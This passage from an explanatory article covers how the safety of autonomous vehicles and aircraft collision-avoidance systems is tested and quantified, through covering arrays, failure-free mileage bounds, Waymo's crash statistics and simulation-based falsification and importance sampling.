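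| 3 | Wet | Day | Crowded |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Empty |

Any two columns in the table contain all four combinations of their values. Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. The tests would find a failure that needs only a wet road and darkness, but would miss one that also needs a crowd.

The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. Suppose engineers testing emergency braking have ten factors, such as speed, rainfall and the pedestrian's clothing, with four classes each. Testing every full combination would take 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, tests. There are 45 ways to choose two factors, each with 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 pairs to cover. There are 120 ways to choose three factors, each with 64 combinations, which makes 7,680 triples. Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs and 120 triples. Covering all pairs therefore takes at least 720/45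 = 16 tests, and covering all triples takes at least 7,680/120 = 64.

Real covering arrays for ten factors with four values each need somewhat more than 16 tests. To cover all 720 pairs in 16 tests, no pair could appear twice, so no two tests could agree on more than one factor. Each value of a factor would appear in exactly four tests, so for every factor, three other tests would agree with the first test. These three would have to be different tests for each factor, and the 15 other tests are enough for only five factors. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) collects the best results then known, and the table below gives those for ten factors with four values each.

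| Factors combined | Combinations to cover | Minimum by simple division | Proven minimum | Smallest known array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 | 76 | 112 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 | 304 | 508 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 1,024 | 1,216 | 2,044 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 | 4,864 | 11,197 |

Somebody may have found smaller arrays since. Charles Colbourn kept a public list of the smallest known sizes for many years, but it disappeared from his university's website in 2025, according to *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026). Archived copies survive, but they give the sizes with only hints about how to construct the arrays.

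Testers rarely need the smallest array and can let a program build a good one. A common algorithm, IPOG, begins with every combination of the first two factors, which takes 16 tests here. It then adds the third factor, giving each test the value that covers the most new pairs, and appends tests for any pairs still missing. It repeats this for each remaining factor. Testers also have to specify which combinations are impossible, such as heavy snow at 30°C. If they delete an impossible test afterwards instead, they also lose any valid pairs that only that test covered.

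### How many conditions a failure needs

Testing pairs or triples of conditions makes sense only if most failures can be triggered by only a few. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compares failure records from several kinds of software by how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure.

The medical evidence came from 342 American recalls of software-controlled devices over 15 years, of which only 109 had reports detailed enough to use. Testing all pairs of conditions could have detected 97% of the flaws in those reports, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions to occur. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives an example of a two-condition failure, which occurred when a device's altitude setting was zero metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute.

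In early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of the failures needed only one or two conditions to occur, and none needed more than six. The third set of records was 329 error reports from a large NASA scientific data system still in development. A single condition was enough to trigger 67% of those failures, two were enough for 93%, and three for 98%.

Pairwise tests did worse on the software closest to an autonomous system, an experimental program aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 probe that planned the spacecraft's operations without human help. Kuhn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which these tests found over 80% of two types of planning bug, but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interfaces. That study did not establish how many conditions it took to trigger the remaining bugs.

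The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, now concludes from such research in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors. Testing every four-way to six-way combination therefore gives very strong assurance, according to NIST, though no guarantee. For autonomous systems, NIST's *Autonomous Systems* recommends testing five-way to seven-way combinations. In the braking example, five-way coverage would take about 2,000 tests, which is easy in a simulator but expensive on a test track.

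For ordinary software, the data make pairwise testing look like a worthwhile, low-effort start, and four-way to six-way testing a sensible target where lives are at stake. The data are much weaker evidence for driverless cars, because none of the records came from a system that learned to recognise pedestrians from examples. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events, as they often do in traffic. For example, a pedestrian who walks behind a van and reappears is a different test from one who stays in view, even if the final scene is identical.

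Analysts can also count the factors behind the same failure differently. NIST describes a fatal crash involving a car in autonomous mode as a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. In *Assured Autonomy*, slides for an American nuclear regulator's workshop, Kuhn counts only two factors in what appears to be the same crash, the white truck and the bright sky. Pairwise tests that included those two factors would have caused the failure if the two were enough, but might well have missed it if height and angle also mattered. A rule about the number of factors is therefore hard to apply to a camera image, which analysts can describe in many ways.

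Some direct evidence comes from a 2023 driving study by Klück and colleagues, quoted by NIST. Combinatorial tests of three factors at a time found every type of fault on the study's list. Random tests and automated searches for failures could also reveal faulty behaviour, but they did not find every type in every experiment.

### What full coverage leaves out

Suppose the engineers run the 24 pairwise tests for emergency braking, always with a clean camera lens. These tests cover all 720 pairs, so coverage is 100%. Somebody then adds dirt on the lens as an eleventh factor with four levels. This creates 160 new pairs, and the old tests include only the 40 in which the lens is clean. Coverage falls to 760 of 880 pairs, or 86%, although neither the car nor the tests have changed. The earlier figure was correct for the factors then listed, which did not include dirt.

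Coverage of the listed factors also depends on how many of them the engineers test in combination. The 112 tests that cover every three-way combination include at most 44% of the four-way combinations, so they could easily miss a failure that occurs only when four particular conditions coincide.

Engineers can at least find gaps in the data they already have by measuring its coverage. Kuhn's slides describe software that detects aeroplanes in satellite images, with one set of 21,151 images from Southern California and another of 10,849 from Northern California. Software trained on the larger, southern set did worse on northern images, but software trained on the northern set had no such trouble with southern images. Kuhn divided each of 12 image features into three ranges and compared which pairs of ranges from different features occurred in each set. The southern set lacked 12% of the pairs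 found in the northern set, while the northern set lacked only 2% of those found in the southern set. This difference could explain why more data gave a worse result, but it is one case explained afterwards, and the explanation considers only the 12 chosen features.

Another way to reduce dependence on experts' lists is to derive the domain from recordings. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a method for this. Each recorded condition becomes a point in a space with one dimension per attribute, such as altitude or speed. A score around each point is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition, the program combines the scores from all the points:

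α = 1 − (1 − α<sub>1</sub>)(1 − α<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − α<sub>N</sub>)

If two nearby points give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and all other points give 0, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The condition belongs to the domain if its total reaches a threshold. The program sets the threshold using recordings held back from the first stage, and the user decides what share of the conditions in those recordings it may wrongly exclude. Engineers can also supply conditions they know are outside the domain. The program then narrows the range over which nearby points contribute to the score, until the totals for these conditions are well below the threshold.

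The group, from the German Aerospace Center, tried the method on artificial domains with up to 12 dimensions and then on a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. That system's true domain was known, so they could check the results. They used 622,110 recorded states for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part, with a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of conditions like those recorded. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted belonged to the domain, but it accepted only 59% of the test conditions in the vertical domain and 46% of those in the horizontal one. This is consistent with the 10% limit, because many of the test conditions came from parts of the domain that the recordings did not cover.

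Excluding a safe condition by mistake makes a system less useful, but including an unsafe one is dangerous, and the method cannot detect that mistake. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived domain shows where the data are dense, not where the system is safe. An unsafe condition in the recordings stays in the domain unless somebody labels it. The method also cannot discover an attribute that nobody recorded, such as dirt on a lens. The group has not tested what happens when labels are wrong or when real use differs from the recordings, and it offers the method as a supplement to expert judgement.

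If the Air Force had applied this method to the positions of F-22s on earlier flights, it would probably have placed the date line outside the domain, because the fighters had never deployed overseas. That would have been a useful warning, but the method would also have excluded every other part of the Pacific where F-22s had not flown. Engineers would still have needed a reason to test the crossing at 180 degrees longitude.

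## How much safety a failure-free record proves

Ordinary driving on public roads can expose a car to conditions its engineers didn't list, so makers of driverless cars like to cite how far their cars have driven without serious harm. How much such a record proves depends on how rare that harm would have been anyway.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of failing in every mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving one mile without failing is 1 − p, so the chance of driving n miles without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is about e<sup>−pn</sup> when p is small. A car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing, and a 5% chance of driving three million.

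Setting e<sup>−pn</sup> equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p, a car must therefore drive about 3/p miles without a failure. The 95% means that a car with a failure rate of p or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure, not that the car has a 95% probability of being safe.

Kalra and Paddock applied this bound to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 2.996, the more exact value of ln 20, by 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup> gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

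A clean record is the cheapest case. Once deaths occur, testers have to estimate a rate from them, and an estimate accurate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate that means 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers also takes longer when the improvement is small:

| Event | American rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to show a rate no higher | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
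|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes testers have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If they accept a 50% chance of missing it, the figure for deaths falls to about 5 billion miles. For an improvement of only 5%, the figure rises to 215 billion.

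Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. In 2016, Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, far too few to establish a death rate. A fleet that already carries passengers accumulates miles much faster, but it makes the public part of the test.

### One failure in a billion hours

Designers of flight controls and similar systems often aim for less than one failure in a billion hours. By the same bound, demonstrating this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of operation. A thousand copies running at once would still take 342 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

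In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A unit that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would come after about 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

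Butler and Finelli also examined some apparent ways round the problem. One is to repair each error as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment by other researchers, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd error alone would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps only with slow systems. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check a system that makes one decision a day in about 16 months, but they would save no time on a flight computer, which already handles ten or more inputs a second. Designers can also have separate teams write several versions of the software, so that if one fails, the others outvote it. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which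 no experiment can establish at such low failure rates.

The reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini also concluded in 1993 that some systems need such high reliability that no feasible amount of failure-free testing alone could establish it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". For example, someone who starts out considering every failure rate equally likely can infer from a thousand failure-free hours only an even chance of another thousand.

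Driverless cars may face a similar requirement. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argued that society would want cars a thousand times safer than human drivers, with one death per billion hours. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driving systems, and were proposing their own mathematical safety model as the alternative to counting miles. They estimated that demonstrating this level of safety would take 30 billion miles. For 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound requires about 90 billion, because a car exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of covering 30 billion miles without a death.

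A system may still be as reliable as its designers hope. Its record just cannot show this, so they need other evidence.

### What earlier evidence is worth

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it drives. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, then revises those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But when failures are very rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which assessors may choose for mathematical convenience.

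Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else. Suppose engineers aimed for a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers, and their earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that they achieved it. They now want 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

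Call the engineers' target ε and the human rate p. The most pessimistic starting belief that fits these facts puts a 90% probability on a rate of exactly ε and the other 10% on a rate barely worse than p. After n clean miles, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

0.9e<sup>−εn</sup> / (0.9e<sup>−εn</sup> + 0.1e<sup>−pn</sup>)

As failure-free miles accumulate, the second term in the denominator shrinks much faster than the first, so the engineers' confidence that they have met their target rises, reaching 95% after 69 million miles. This is a quarter of RAND's 275 million. But if they start with only 10% confidence, the same calculation requires 476 million miles. Starting at 50% requires about 273 million, close to RAND's figure, and starting at 95% requires no road miles.

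Earlier evidence can therefore reduce the miles required by about 200 million, but only if it justifies the 90% confidence, which Zhao and colleagues chose as an example and did not estimate for a real car. They suggest that such confidence might come from a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without using machine learning, since engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The assessor would ask how many systems verified in the same way later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This is a reasonable way to estimate the confidence, provided that enough comparable systems exist.

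With this method, no number of failure-free miles can support a claim stronger than the engineers' original target, because the assessor gave no reason to believe anything better. A single death also greatly increases the miles required. To show fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the engineers would need 3.88 billion miles even with their 90% confidence, whereas a Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely at first requires 1.15 billion. The method requires more miles because it assumes the worst case, in which a "safe" car is almost perfect, and a death is very strong evidence against an almost perfect car.

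### Waymo's record

Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, now has a record long enough for these calculations to matter. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost all of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Austin, with a further 8.6 million in Atlanta. The cars had 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers.

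This means about 3 such crashes where average human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals using an exact Poisson method for counts of rare events. For three crashes, the interval is roughly 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles. Even the upper end is far below the human benchmark, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark.

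The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too little on freeways for a statistical comparison. The human figures come from police reports and official mileage for the same counties, with more weight on the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo could not adjust them for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raised the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report. It did not do this for serious injuries, so that comparison may be slightly unfair to Waymo. However, Waymo marked a crash "unknown" for serious injury if it could not obtain the police report in time, so the count of three might be too low.

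Waymo has an interest in these results, and it chose the benchmark. But the law requires the crash reports, the data are public, and the methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the 82% Waymo now reports.

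The agreement is less exact than it looks. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. They used the whole urban area and didn't adjust for unreported injuries, while Waymo concentrated on the streets its cars use, which are probably more dangerous. Waymo's own rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below Teoh's. The 47% figure understates the reduction, because Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that the police may never have heard about. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that it is more certain that Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than how much lower it is.

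Empty cars also make the record look better, because they have nobody inside to be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of the more serious crashes involving driverless cars from all companies injured somebody, against 66% for human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that they cannot explain everything, because its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less common.

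The outside studies still depend on the companies for some of their evidence. Waymo supplied the mileage, and operators write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and compared its answers with the separately recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes the contact data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only 7. The model's errors may partly explain this, though Jang attributes it to how operators describe the crashes.

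### Whether the miles are enough for deaths

The distance Waymo's cars have driven is now very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not yet support a claim that they cause fewer deaths. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for that claim, and it does not report deaths separately. Its roughly three crashes with a serious injury or worse could include anywhere from zero to three fatal ones.

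Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would only show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the national figure of 1.09. The national figure is also a poor match because it covers freeways and motorcycles. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. Excluding freeways, human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six fatal crashes. The probability of one or none would be below 2%, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for such a record. The probability of two or fewer would be about 6%, so a record of two would not meet the usual 95% standard.

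This calculation is rough because the mix of cities has changed since 2024. But it shows that the answer now depends on one or two crashes, and that a larger fleet could settle the question fairly soon, at least for city streets. RAND's estimate of 11 billion miles assumed an improvement of only 20%, and testers need far fewer miles to detect a much larger improvement.

### What a good average hides

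An overall crash rate averages the crash rate in each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs in real use (the operational profile). A car can therefore fail badly in a rare condition without much effect on the overall rate.

Suppose that a car meets a cyclist carrying a ladder once every 100,000 miles, or about 2,713 times in 271.3 million miles. If the car never failed, the zero-failure bound on its failure rate with such cyclists would be 3/2,713, or about 0.11%. Now suppose that it meets a burst water main at night once every 50 million miles, or about five times in the same distance. If the car handled all five without failing, the bound would be about 45%, because a car that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of five successes in a row (0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05).

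Both conditions could coexist with an excellent average. If the car crashed seriously at 40% of burst water mains, this would add only 0.008 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 from all causes for human drivers. The car would also have about an 8% chance of passing all five without a crash. Unless somebody had listed burst water mains as a condition, nobody would count the encounters or notice how few there had been.

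A passenger choosing a taxi may care mainly about the average, and a car with this flaw could still be much safer than a human driver. Somebody verifying the car needs to find the flaw, which is predictable and perhaps easy to repair, but a good average gives no reason to look for it. The flaw also becomes dangerous when the operational profile changes. In a city with old pipes, where the car met a burst main every 500,000 miles, it would cause 0.8 serious crashes per million miles, almost four times the human benchmark.

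Distance can also mislead because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, a company could accumulate miles on empty roads, where other drivers never test the car's decisions. Waymo's taxis go where passengers want in busy cities, but a mileage figure alone doesn't show whether the roads were empty.

### New cities, roads and software

The zero-failure bound assumes a constant failure rate, so it applies only while the car and its conditions stay much the same. Because Waymo's cities get almost no snow, its record provides almost no evidence about safety in snow. Miles on city streets cannot replace freeway miles as evidence either, because freeways have higher speeds and, on most days, no pedestrians.

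A short record in a new city proves little by itself. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have averaged only about two such crashes over the same distance, with about a 15% chance of having none. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate in Austin 3% higher than human drivers', but that rate is based on just two crashes, so it is equally weak evidence of a problem.

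Insurers have to set a price even when evidence is limited. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) adapts their usual solution of mixing a city's own record with the average for all cities. The weight on the city's own record rises from 0 towards 1 as evidence accumulates. With 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, the weights for four cities were between 0.12 and 0.46, so the shared average counted for more than the local record in all four. Jang would also like to give more weight to cities with similar roads and traffic, but estimates that detecting whether this improves predictions would take about twelve cities. More than 90% of the miles came from three metropolitan areas.

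Zhao and colleagues treat a move to a new city and a new version of the software as the same problem. If a car has driven the 69 million clean miles that were enough in the earlier example and its makers then update the software, the further miles needed depend on how sure they are that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. If they are certain, they need none. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, they need about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The requirement can rise this much because the makers started with 90% confidence that the old version had met a very demanding target, but are only 80% sure that the new one is as safe as the old.

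Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strictest view, that changing a single line of planning software means restarting the count. This is too strict if engineers can show what the line affects. But Zhao and colleagues stress that a long series of successful updates doesn't make the next one safe. A forecast based on the trend would miss a bad update until the new version began to fail.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. The combined total fairly measures what the service has done so far, and recent releases contribute more miles because the fleet has grown. It is weaker evidence about the current release, which may be only weeks old and may have been issued because of a recall. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether each release is safe enough.

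Repairing a known flaw usually makes a car safer, but it also weakens the statistical case for the car's safety. Whether the figure is 19 million or 170 million miles depends on how confident makers can be in the update before it reaches the road. To justify 99% confidence, they need to test the old and new versions in the same difficult conditions, including ones that real traffic might produce only five times in 271 million miles.

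## Searching for failures in simulation

Testers can simulate a burst water main at night as often as they like without endangering anybody. They use simulators for two tasks that people often confuse: finding failures so that engineers can fix them, and estimating how often failures will happen in real use. A search that favours dangerous situations finds failures quickly, but the share of its simulated drives that end in a crash is almost no guide to how often the car will crash on the road.

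### Steering towards a failure

Falsification means searching for a case that breaks a stated requirement. The tester needs a simulator, a list of things to vary and a score for how close each run came to breaking the requirement. For emergency braking, the score could be the gap left between the car and the pedestrian when the car stops. A program runs a scenario, changes it slightly, runs it again and keeps the change if the score falls. It repeats this until the car hits the pedestrian or the search runs out of time.

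In the earlier example, a car recognises a pedestrian at night from 40 metres away and needs v²/14 metres to stop. A search that starts at 75 km/h, where the car stops 9 metres short of the pedestrian, and goes up in steps of 5 km/h finds a gap of about 5 metres at 80 km/h, 0.2 metres at 85 km/h and a collision at 90 km/h. The search keeps raising the speed because the score drops each time, and it finds the collision in four runs.

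A badly chosen score can lead the search away from failures. Java's Math.abs should never return a negative number, so the obvious score to minimize is the number it returns. That score falls as the input approaches zero, so the search settles there, about two billion away from the only input that fails. Falsification works best where danger grows gradually, as it often does in traffic, and much less well for isolated software faults.

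### The likeliest path to a failure

Finding a collision is easy if the simulator allows any behaviour, because an oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

The search program tries to make the system fail. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by another aircraft, and a model of normal behaviour supplies the probability of that disturbance. The program receives the logarithm of this probability as a reward, which is more negative for rarer disturbances. At the end it receives a bonus for a failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path to failure has the highest total reward. For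 example, three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each reduce the total reward by 6.9, while a single one with a probability of 0.00001 reduces it by 11.5, so the three more common disturbances score higher when both paths lead to failure.

The group tried this on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near-collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 realistic starting positions for two aircraft, and found a near-collision from 18 of those positions. With three aircraft, it found one from 25 of another 100 positions. Given the same computing time, ordinary random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters.

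In almost six million randomly generated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in 1.7 of every 10,000, about a fifth fewer than TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. The 18% is not a failure rate, but the search showed how the remaining failures arise. In one encounter, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the pilot began the instructed climb from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, the messages exchanged between pairs of aircraft contradicted one another, and all three aircraft received the same climb rate. The developers already knew about that flaw and were working on it.

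Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side, looking for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. Of 2,700 starting positions, 10 led to a near-collision with ACAS X alone and, in a separate search, 22 led to one with TCAS alone. The technique suits software updates because engineers can look for conditions that the old version handled and the new one does not.

Early demonstrations on road vehicles mostly used simple research software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that supported the work. In their simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary runs. After training, adaptive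 stress testing caused a collision in 95% of 300 runs, but it kept finding much the same crash. A second method, which trains a generative model on the error patterns that bring the truck closest to a collision, caused only nine collisions (3% of runs), but these were more useful because they were more likely to occur and more varied. In four of the nine, no truck could have braked hard enough, so engineers could attribute only the other five to the planner.

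The search also needs checking. In Warner and colleagues' trial runs, changing only the learning rate cut the share of runs with a collision from 96% to 3%. With a safer planner or fewer runs, a team that chose the wrong learning rate might have found no collisions.

### Estimating how often failures happen

Ordinary simulation estimates a failure rate by counting failures in runs that represent real use. If the runs contain k failures, chance alone makes the count vary by about √k, so the relative error is about 1/√k. An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. If the car fails in one run out of a million, that means 100 million runs. (This is the standard error. To be 95% confident of being within 10%, the tester needs nearly four times as many.)

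Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Suppose that another vehicle cuts in abruptly in one run out of 10,000, and that the car being tested crashes in 1% of those runs and in no others. The crash rate is then one in a million. If the tester makes the other vehicle cut in abruptly in half of all runs, this is 5,000 times too often, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. In 20,000 runs there will be about 10,000 abrupt cut-ins and 100 crashes. Their weighted total is 100/5,000, or 0.02, and dividing by 20,000 runs gives one in a million. The error is about 10%, the same as with 100 million ordinary runs.

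The correction is valid only if every kind of failure can still occur in the altered simulation, and even then it can mislead. Suppose the car also crashes in one in a million runs without a cut-in, perhaps because of a software fault, so its true crash rate is two in a million. The 10,000 runs without a cut-in have only a 1% chance of including such a crash. In 99 experiments out of 100, the tester will report half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%. In the remaining one, a single heavily weighted crash will make the estimate about 50 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many experiments is correct, but the tester runs only one. Importance sampling is therefore safest when the tester already knows roughly where the failures are.

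The best-known demonstration on cars is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). Its simulated traffic followed recorded human driving, except that a neural network decided when one nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, and with what probability. Most moments in traffic are harmless and would have obscured the few informative ones during training, so the group deleted them, which in one experiment removed 99.3% of all time steps. On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 tests on average, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed in ordinary simulated traffic. The group also ran 234 million ordinary tests as a check, and the weighted crash rates agreed with the results.

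Some of the same researchers have since developed a procedure that an independent body could use. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, and *Part II* reports how Autoware, an open-source driving program, performed. In simulated city traffic, Autoware crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also showed that it could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, a fault that its developers then repaired. Autoware crashed too often to show how much effort the method saves, because ordinary simulation would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, that would take about 33 million miles.

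Two other recent papers test the statistics more rigorously. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) found that, in a simulated car-following task, the error shrank almost in inverse proportion to the number of runs. With ordinary sampling, a hundred times as many runs reduce the error only tenfold. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to language models, altering a model's internal weights to make a rare output more common and then correcting for the change. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion, and had independent estimates of the probabilities for comparison, which driving researchers seldom have.

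All these estimates depend on the model of normal behaviour. A program that learns to predict what drivers usually do tends to leave out rare behaviour. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) compares its own generator with a predictor that kept only the six most likely patterns from its training, so dangerous ones were under-represented. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents a program that looks up real crashes from similar situations and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. Both approaches should produce more believable crashes, but people may make different mistakes around driverless cars, and records of human crashes would not include those.

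### Whether hard tests show what testers think

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many test methods neither find failures efficiently nor allow valid conclusions. Part of their objection about validity is that other simulated vehicles, rather than the system under test, cause many of the crashes. A review they cite attributed 151 of the 192 crashes generated by one search tool to the other vehicles, and with another method those vehicles caused all 1,109 crashes. Crash counts can also exaggerate the number of faults. For example, 52 accidents from a third tool included only four distinct cases.

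Passing a test can be just as uninformative. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed and can collide only if both are within five metres of the merge point at once. If one is more than ten metres closer to that point, they will not collide even if the car under test ignores the other.

Their objection about efficiency is more original. Testers concentrate on hard cases because they assume that a car that passes those will also pass easier ones. Li and colleagues ran eight openly available driving programs in simulation, and this assumption failed for five of them. All four of those that rely on a single neural network or similar AI model sometimes crashed in a test despite passing a harder version of it. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases in the affected scenarios.

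Testers also assume that a car that can brake safely from one speed can do so from every lower speed it passes through while stopping. A car driven by a program called Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it slowed through that speed from 30. A car travelling at 27.5 metres per second covers 26 metres in just under a second, so the difference might simply come from the time Apollo takes to start braking hard. In that case Apollo's behaviour is consistent, and the tester should have included whether the brakes were already on when describing the condition. Either way, the test from 30 metres per second did not cover an obstacle that first appears when the car is closer and travelling at 27.5.

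Commercial systems may be more consistent than these eight programs, but their makers would have to show it. Li and colleagues recommend designing driving software to be consistent from the start. They also recommend short tests in which the car must give way to another vehicle that obeys the traffic rules, because testers can then calculate the hardest case the car could still survive. The second recommendation is sound for a single merge or crossing but much harder to follow in dense traffic.

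Nobody seems to have replied to the criticism directly, though later work answers part of it. Warner and colleagues separated unavoidable crashes from the planner's mistakes. Liu and colleagues left out cases that would need harder braking than human drivers had managed in the recorded data. But their procedure also certifies individual driving skills, and their 95% confidence in a certified skill depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Li and colleagues found a similar assumption to be false for several programs. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) repeats the objection, arguing that current AI drivers lack the consistency that such shortcuts require. The objection largely does not apply to importance sampling, because it estimates a rate from weighted random runs and does not infer success in easy cases from success in hard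 ones.

### The gap between simulation and reality

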